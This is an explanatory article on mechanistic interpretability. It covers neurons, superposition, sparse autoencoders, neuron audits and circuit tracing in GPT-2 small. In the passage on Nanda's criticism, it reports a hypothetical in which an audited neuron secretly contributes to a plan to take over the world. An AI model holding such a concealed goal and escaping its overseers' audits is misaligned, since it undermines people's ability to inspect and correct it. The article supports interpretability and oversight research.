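# How the parts of trained neural networks combine to perceive, learn and reason, and what tracing them establishes

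## Networks, their parts and the ways researchers intervene on them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output may rank a thousand kinds of object or every word that could come next. Such networks now classify images, write prose and computer code, and work through mathematical problems. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the outputs improve. The finished network works by whatever method those numbers encode, rather than by rules that a person wrote.

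Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover that method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering the network to produce a specification of what it computes, ideally as explicit as pseudocode. The paper contrasts this with behavioural work, which treats the network as a black box and studies only which outputs go with which inputs.

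The field borrows much of its vocabulary from psychology. Perception here means identifying what an input contains, such as the objects in a picture. Learning means getting better at a task, either through changes to the network during training or from examples in the input while the network stays fixed. Reasoning means reaching an answer by way of intermediate results. These words name tasks, and applying them to a network does not imply that it performs the tasks as people do.

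### Units, weights and the forward pass

The basic part of a neural network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, often max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the layers before it, and a forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

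A network small enough to check by hand shows how units combine. Suppose that one unit outputs 1 when a picture has a window in its upper half and 0 when it does not, and that another does the same for wheels in the lower half. A "car" unit takes both:

car = max(0, window above + wheels below − 1.5)

An output unit doubles the result to give a score, and the network answers "car" when the score exceeds 0.5.

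| Picture | Window above | Wheels below | Sum − 1.5 | Car unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| House | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shopping trolley | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Neither cue alone activates the car unit, because its bias is −1.5. If the bias were −0.5, the house and the trolley would each score 1, and the same wiring would compute "window or wheels" instead of "window and wheels".

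### Recognition out of many simple detectors

The idea that many small detectors could together recognise a pattern, even if each recognises little by itself, is older than any network that worked well. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed it for pattern-recognition problems that nobody can fully specify in advance. He arranged his detectors, which he called demons, in four levels. Data demons store the input and pass it on. Computational demons perform calculations on it. Cognitive demons weigh the results, and each produces a "shriek" that is louder when its evidence is stronger. A machine for reading letters might have one cognitive demon for R and another for P. A decision demon at the top picks the loudest. Selfridge arrived at the computational level by noticing that the cognitive demons had some calculations in common, which he assigned to a shared set of sub-demons. He also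 thought that an assembly of nearly independent modules would be easier to modify than a machine in which everything interacts.

Selfridge conceded that nobody could know the ideal set of demons beforehand, and he wanted the system to improve itself. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave layered networks a general way to do that. Training starts from small random weights. A forward pass produces outputs y, and the error E = ½ Σ (y − d)² measures how far they are from the desired outputs d. A backward pass then computes, layer by layer from the output down, how much a small change to each weight would change E. The procedure moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers E, and the cycle repeats. The task determines what the input and output units represent, but not what the hidden units between them should respond to.

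"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) contains an early example of working out a network's mechanism from its trained weights. The network had to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, it did so with only two hidden units. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical row summed to zero. A negative bias then kept both hidden units off, and a positive bias switched the output on. The three weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible half-rows produced a different sum, which only its mirror image could cancel.

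In a larger example, Rumelhart and colleagues represented two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, as 104 facts, such as who is whose aunt. They trained the network on 100 of the facts, and it got the other four right. Four cases are a weak test of generalisation, and what the hidden units learned to encode is more informative. The input gave each of the 24 people a separate unit and contained no information about how they were related. Yet among the six hidden units that received this input, one mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

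No single hidden unit in that network represents Colin or his aunt. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, in which each entity has its own unit, from distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. Distributed representations make generalisation automatic. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also alter the effects of similar patterns, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. But distributed representations are harder to interpret. Hinton and colleagues warned that people who wire up a network by hand, with one unit per concept, easily come to believe that they understand it, and that this belief is often illusory when the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

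Training has since grown vastly in scale, but the division of labour is the same. Engineers choose the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights, and training determines the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, wrote that its Claude models' strategies arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". But an experimenter can record every weight and every activation, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and the difficulty is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They add that practitioners found today's training methods largely by trial and error, so theory offers little help in predicting which mechanism a given training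 run will produce.

If the mechanism is in the weights, one can try to read it there, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with their two hidden units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed doing this for a full-sized image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. They staked the programme on three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and is often just a single neuron.
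- Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, often with fewer than a dozen features, and researchers can study it as rigorously as they can study a feature.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called their three claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They supported the claims about features and circuits with thousands of hours of work on single neurons, including a car detector that combines windows above with wheels below, much as the toy unit does. For universality they had, by their own account, only anecdotal evidence that a couple of simple kinds of detector recurred in several vision networks. They also proposed a test that the programme could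 fail, which is that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Later work has narrowed the claim about features. Olah and colleagues had already found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and they suggested that the cause was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues, reviewing six more years of work, treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

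### The parts of a transformer

InceptionV1 processes images. Most language models use a different architecture, the transformer. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

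Inside, each token position has a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. It begins as a list of numbers that depends on the token, and every layer adds to it in two steps. If h is the stream when it enters a layer,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (The equations leave out a rescaling step.) Because each step is an addition, the final vector equals the initial one plus everything that the layers wrote along the way. Researchers can therefore split a prediction into contributions from individual parts, which is why Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field. The contributions are not independent of each other, though: what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers have already written.

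Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head multiplies that position's query by the key of each position it can attend to (in a language model, itself and those before it). It then divides the products by a constant and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. If the results for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the first position receives about 79% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and writes a transformed version of the sum into the stream. In a sentence about Anna, such a head might carry information from the position of "Anna" to the position of a later "she".

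An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons like those described above. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, adds biases, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The toy car unit would fit into such a layer, with its two incoming weights in the first matrix, its −1.5 among the biases and its doubling in the second matrix. Drawing on earlier studies, Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP layers as often transforming it and retrieving stored facts, though this is a tendency rather than a strict rule. The parts also vary among current models. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, replaces the plain MLP layer with a "mixture of experts", a set of smaller MLPs of which only a few run for each token.

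After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities.

### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have a handful of standard ways to examine these parts, and the toy network is large enough to show them all.

To probe a network, a researcher runs many inputs through it without changing it, records the activations at some point, and trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the input from them. In the toy network, a probe that classifies a picture as a car when the car unit's activation is above 0.25 is right about all four pictures. A probe for wheels on the same unit can be right about at most three, because the unit outputs 0 for the trolley as well as for the house and the field. A probe for wheels on the two cue units, one layer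 earlier, is right about all four, so the information about wheels is fully available there and partly lost in the next layer. A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes. Setting the wheels unit to 0 while the network processes the car lowers the sum from 0.5 to −0.5, so the car unit outputs 0 and the score drops from 1 to 0. Many researchers instead substitute the component's average activation, which removes its information about the particular input without forcing it to an unusual value. The two methods can give different results. In a collection of street photographs where 80% show wheels, the wheels unit's average activation is 0.8. With that value substituted, the car unit outputs 1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, the score is 0.6, and the network still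 answers "car".

In activation patching, the researcher chooses two inputs that differ in some respect, records an activation from the run on one and inserts it into the run on the other. The house scores 0, but inserting the wheels activation from the car makes the car unit compute 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which raises the score to 1. Inserting the window activation instead leaves the score at 0, since that activation was 1 in both runs. The difference in score between the two pictures therefore comes from the wheels activation. This result applies only to this pair of inputs. Inserting the same wheels activation into the run on the empty field leaves the score at 0, because there is no window for it to combine with.

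Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, at a chosen strength, whatever the input. In the toy network, a natural direction for "car" raises both cue units equally. At strength 0.5, it changes the house's activations from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), and the score rises from 0 to 1. The empty field still scores 0 at that strength. Its score passes 0.5 only at strengths above 0.875, where the network answers "car" to a picture of bare grass. Steering can also subtract the direction, and a strength of −0.25 is enough to reduce a real car's score to 0. At strength 3, the empty field scores 9, a score no picture could produce, so strong steering can put a network into states it never enters in ordinary use.

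All of this is easy in the toy example because its units are labeled. In a trained network, the researcher must first decide what to read or replace: a single neuron, a direction across thousands of neurons, an attention head or something larger.

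## What counts as a component

Explanations of trained networks use four main kinds of unit: the single neuron, a direction in activation space, a feature from a learned dictionary, and the attention head. Some researchers also work with larger modules built from many of these. The choice of unit affects whether a mechanism looks simple or complicated. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated properties, the single weight between them affects 25 possible links between properties, so its value reveals little about any one link.

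### Four candidate units

The network's architecture defines its neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes a single neuron from an arbitrary mixture of neurons. But a neuron is useful in an explanation only if a description covers the inputs that activate it.

A direction can combine many neurons, and the dot product v · h measures how far activations h extend along a direction v of length 1. Using directions as units relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes as the proposal that linear directions in activation space represent concepts. Some such assumption is hard to avoid in the residual stream, because the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. If we ignore the rescaling step, we could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to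 it, and get a model with the same outputs but different coordinates.

Some properties take more than one direction to represent. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects evidence that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circular loops, and the years of history along smooth curves. A loop takes up at least two dimensions, so no single direction can put the seven days in their cyclic order.

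Any activation space contains infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs a reason to pick out some of them. A probe picks the direction that best predicts a property the researcher already had in mind. A dictionary method doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It looks for one fixed set of directions that can rebuild all of the activations, using only a few directions at a time. These directions are the dictionary features.

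Attention heads, like neurons, are part of the network's architecture. A head can be described by which positions it attends to and what it copies from them. This works well if the head does the same thing in every context, but a head, like a neuron, can do several unrelated things. Chris Olah, who heads interpretability research at Anthropic, wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, his team's online journal, that he would once have ranked this "attention superposition" far below superposition in general as an open problem.

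### Cats, cars and superposition

The best-known hard case is neuron 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that it was not detecting something these images had in common, because artificial images optimised to activate it as strongly as possible contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious shared element. They called such neurons polysemantic. If this reading is right, the neuron's activity alone is not enough for a researcher or a later neuron to distinguish a cat from a car.

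Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and lists three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise: features may be at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons, the network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may compose its representations without features at all. As an example of the first, suppose that in a layer of two neurons, "cat" adds (1, 1) to the activations and "car" adds (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, even though the layer has no more features than neurons and a rotation would separate them.

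In superposition the features outnumber the neurons, so no rotation can give each feature a neuron of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this case in networks small enough to analyse completely. The network receives a list x of feature values, squeezes it into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to recover the list:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

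With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were often active. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

A network can represent five features, A to E, with two activations by giving them directions of length 1 at angles of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The drawback is that these directions overlap. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other pairs. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction.

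| Active features | A reads | B reads | C reads | D reads | E reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When A is active alone, adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying max(0, x) removes the interference, leaving A at 0.69 and everything else at 0. Neighbours such as A and B are also both recovered when they are active together. But if A and C are active together, both are set to 0 and only B remains positive, although B is not in the input. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, describes a similar confusion in which a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at once might decode them as "apple".

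Half of the ten possible pairs cause this error, so the arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 0.1% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Many properties of language and images are rare. For example, most sentences are not about the Golden Gate Bridge, and most photographs contain no snails. Interference between features can also be smaller in larger layers. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so a layer can hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two.

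The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes, the vertical neuron's activation is 0.95 for B and 0.59 for C. This can happen even if B and C have nothing in common. Superposition was troubling because the properties that share a neuron could therefore be nearly arbitrary.

### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

If superposition is the right account, the neurons of a layer hold a compressed version of a longer list of features, and a researcher can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network for doing this. It takes a vector of activations x from one place in the model and computes

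f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f has many more entries than x, one for each dictionary feature, and most of them should be zero for any given input. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions (plus a constant b_d). Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

while keeping each column of W_d at length 1. The first term measures how badly the features rebuild the original activations. The second adds up the feature activations and charges for them at the rate λ, which favours descriptions that use few features. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards from the inputs on which each feature is most active.

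The pentagon example shows why penalizing activity helps. When feature B is active alone, the two neurons have activations (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary containing only the two neuron axes can rebuild these exactly, with a penalty of (0.31 + 0.95)λ = 1.26λ. A dictionary with an entry for B's own direction also rebuilds them exactly, but with a penalty of only λ. Given enough inputs with only one active feature, training therefore moves the dictionary's entries away from the neuron axes and towards the pentagon's directions.

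*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer and split its 512 MLP neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Other researchers later trained autoencoders on InceptionV1 and used them to split some of its polysemantic neurons into features with narrower meanings.

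In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Its researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal activation and asked the model about its physical form, its answer described it as the bridge. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* that the researchers also examined single neurons in the model and found them harder to interpret than the features.

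The dictionary was far from a complete description of the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the features were never active in the sample the researchers checked. Transcoders, a later variant of these autoencoders that approximates what an MLP layer computes, provide features for the attribution graphs that researchers use to trace a model's steps on a prompt.

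### Problems with dictionary features

The loss function rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, but neither accuracy nor sparsity guarantees that a feature is part of the network's own computation. Anthropic's researchers cautioned in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a lower loss does not reliably mean more useful features, and that people still need to inspect the features.

One difficulty is that a larger dictionary trained on the same activations may split one feature into several narrower ones, such as a feature for a city into features for its districts, landmarks and sports teams. Both dictionaries can be readable, and there may be no fact about which is the right size. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that, on some versions of the superposition account, asking for the correct number of features is not a well-posed question.

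Absorption is harder to notice, and it follows from the penalty on feature activity. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along one direction and the word "short" along a perpendicular one, and the token "short" activates both with strength 1. Two separate dictionary features would reconstruct this with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between them reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a feature for "short" that has absorbed the information about its first letter. The "starts with S" feature then responds to "stone" and "silver" but not to "short", so a researcher who ablates it to remove knowledge of first letters leaves that knowledge intact for "short". This exception can arise from the dictionary even if the model represents the first letter of "short" the same way it represents those of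 other words.

The dictionary can also change with the random seed, the number that fixes an autoencoder's starting weights. Two training runs on identical activations can produce different features with similar losses. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's overview rather than a technical study, reports that teams that mapped the same model got different results. It also reports that a feature labeled "God" responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God.

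In a control experiment that raised a more basic doubt, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still got features that seemed interpretable. The usual summary scores often failed to show whether a set of features reflected anything the model had learned. Random networks may yield such features because the text itself already has the structure of many rare properties, which the networks largely preserve, or because they create superposition of their own. Some features from trained models clearly did come from learned computation, so not all dictionary features are artefacts. But an interpretable feature is weak evidence about what training produced unless the same procedure fails to find it in an untrained network.

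Dictionary features have also done poorly in practical comparisons. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models with them, they did worse than even simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics on the website of Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, cites these results and criticizes autoencoder training as more art than science. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment does not refute these criticisms, because pushing activations far along a direction can change a model's output whether or not the model ordinarily uses that direction.

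### Sparse circuits made of neurons

These problems renewed interest in the neuron, the unit that autoencoders were meant to replace. Arora and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons it takes to account for a particular behaviour, rather than whether each neuron has one meaning. They found that a description using MLP neurons can be about as sparse as one using dictionary features, and it doesn't require training a second network.

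Their method estimates each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a small change in that activation. In the toy car network, the wheels unit has an activation of 1, and the score rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in the activation, so the estimate is 2. Ablating the unit lowers the score by only 1, because the car unit cannot go below zero. Gradients are a fast way to select candidate neurons in a large network, but researchers still have to intervene on those neurons to confirm their effects.

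On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, such as whether "keys" takes "is" or "are", about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons encoded intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

A hundred neurons is a small number for a language model, so the result weakens the argument that neurons are too tangled to use. It does not establish that those neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" could also respond to something unrelated in Korean poetry, and a study of subject-verb agreement would not detect that. This may not matter much for tracing one behaviour, but it matters a great deal for predicting what else editing the neuron would change.

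### A V-shape detector

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable building blocks. He had co-written the 2020 work on InceptionV1, and in 2023 he had started an OpenAI project that found very few readable neurons in a language model. He argues that he and much of the field misread this evidence, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

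He now describes the cat and car neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle share this outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These cases are the best evidence for the new description, because nobody would expect a neuron for "cats and cars" to respond to a pool table.

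They do not fully account for the whiskers and shiny car fronts in the optimised images of 2020. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The outline may therefore explain part of the response, and cat or car details the rest. A direct test would compare the neuron's responses to photographs of cats and cars without a V-shaped outline with its responses to equally sharp V shapes that belong to neither. If it responded strongly to the first group and weakly to the second, "V shape" would be a poor description, even if it fit the collected examples well.

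Generalising from this case, Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and that researchers missed this because they described neurons with nouns. For most of the remaining cases he proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it develops during training. One language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each addition is closely related to the one before, though the combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. By contrast, superposition groups properties because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

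Another of his examples shows how a limited tool can make a neuron look arbitrary. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

The essay also revisits the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2020 Olah and colleagues found that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, and they supposed that later neurons would recover the car feature. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same form. He blames the disorder in the network's late layers on architectural problems and weak tools. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with more modern architectural improvements,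 and judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable. He and his colleagues had once found almost none there. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had neurons for coarser categories, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

This challenges the historical evidence for superposition more directly than it challenges superposition itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that a trained network can pack five features into two dimensions when the features are rare enough. That result doesn't establish whether large networks do the same, and an image classifier with a thousand categories may have less need to share neurons among features than a model of all written language.

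### The neuron audits and their critics

Cammarata has done preliminary audits of language models. His audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, covers the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range, called poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a further audit of GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 MLP neurons.

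| Audit | Neurons examined | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 | GPT-4's short explanation earns a high enough score | about 1.7% on the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | one main job, offshoots allowed | about 90% |

Both the model and the criterion changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the jump does not measure progress on a single scale, as Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. In the 2023 project described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from examples of its activations. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on further text, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched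 the real activations. A low score could mean that the neuron had many unrelated meanings or that GPT-4 had explained it poorly. OpenAI noted at the time that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans and that the method worked less well on larger models. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8.

The two criteria would probably give different results for the "do it yourself" neuron. Predictions based on the explanation "the letters iy" would miss the neuron's later offshoots and score lower, while the newer audits could count those offshoots as part of one main job. The GPT-2 XL audit at least holds the model constant. With a sample of 500 neurons, chance alone would shift the 70% by only about four percentage points either way, so sample size is a much smaller concern than the meaning of "one".

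Cammarata concedes that the figures depend on where the auditor sets the thresholds. Weak activations tend to come from more loosely related material. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines. In small sets that he examined more closely, he judged that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. He advises against treating any single score as precise.

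Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about how broad a description may be. An ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any dozen images or phrases, and a vague enough theme will also cover the next dozen. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a forum post about GPT-2 XL that predates the essay, makes the opposite point with the word "gate". People whose culture has separate concepts for pedestrian and vehicle gates would think the English word had two unrelated meanings, although English speakers see only one. Both worries are reasonable, and the best way to choose between them is to test what a description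 predicts. A useful description should be narrow enough to rule inputs out, and someone who has not seen the neuron's activations should be able to use it to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron.

Automated methods can also reach a different count from the same kind of evidence. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to break the conditions under which a neuron activates into small, testable statements and group the similar ones. It can divide a single neuron into separate clusters for, for example, causation and the use of prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a version without the refinement step produced about five clusters per neuron. This does not refute the 90% estimate, because an auditor could regard the five clusters as variants of one function. The answer depends heavily on how one decides whether two meanings are related.

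Nanda also objects that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have seen all of it. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. The objection fits his team's earlier decision, described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), to give up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and turn to methods that it could test on concrete safety tasks. The lyrics on Potts's website include a similar complaint that the field's advanced methods are often no better than simple data analysis. A catalogue of readable neurons would also have to be compared with simple data analysis.

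Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper, which IBTimes UK described as still to come, and Head Topics noted that the work had not been peer reviewed. Until other researchers can check the sampling and the judgements, the 90% is best read as an informed estimate by someone with long experience of looking at neurons. Even if the figure is confirmed, a full explanation would also have to cover how neurons connect into circuits, which a list of their individual meanings does not provide. Head Topics attributes this objection to Nanda, while other coverage attributes it to Hilton, another critic of the essay.

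## How components are shown to combine into circuits

Suppose ablation shows that two parts of a network, A and B, both matter for an answer. A may affect the answer only by changing B, or A and B may each contribute to it separately. Ablation gives the same list of important parts in both cases. To distinguish them, an experimenter can change A while holding B at its original activation. If the answer still changes, A has a route to the output that bypasses B.

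To define a circuit, researchers treat a network's forward pass as a graph. The nodes are parts such as neurons, features or attention heads, and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one is an input to the other. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges that carries out one behaviour. A full description also includes what information passes along each edge.

### How one attention head affects another

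Because heads compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream, a vector that one head adds there can change any of the three in a later head:

- A change in the query alters what the later head looks for.
- A change in a key alters which positions match the query, and so what the head finds.
- A change in a value alters what the head copies from a position when it attends there.

Researchers call the combining of components "composition". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) attributes much of a transformer's power to it, because heads that work alone can do little more than relate pairs of tokens by simple statistics.

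Suppose, using invented numbers, that a head gives three earlier names the scores 2, 2 and 2, so each receives a third of its attention. If a head in an earlier layer writes a vector that changes the later head's query and lowers two of the scores to 0, the remaining name receives about 79% of the attention. The later head then copies mostly that name, although neither its weights nor the vectors at the three names have changed.

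### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit that relies on all three kinds of composition in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects, and the indirect object scored higher than the subject in 99.3% of them.

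That percentage comes from comparing only two names, and some other word may score higher than both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports that GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of its prompts correctly.

A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this.

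| Class of head | Heads | Active at | Mainly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
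| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | helps to supply "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

They worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets everything after the altered head respond, so it mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through other heads. Path patching isolates the route from one head to one receiver, which can be the final output or the query, key or value of a later head. It takes four forward passes:

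1. Run the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original sentence with the chosen head's output taken from the second run and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert only that recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

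If the logit difference drops in the last run, the model was using information that travelled along that route.

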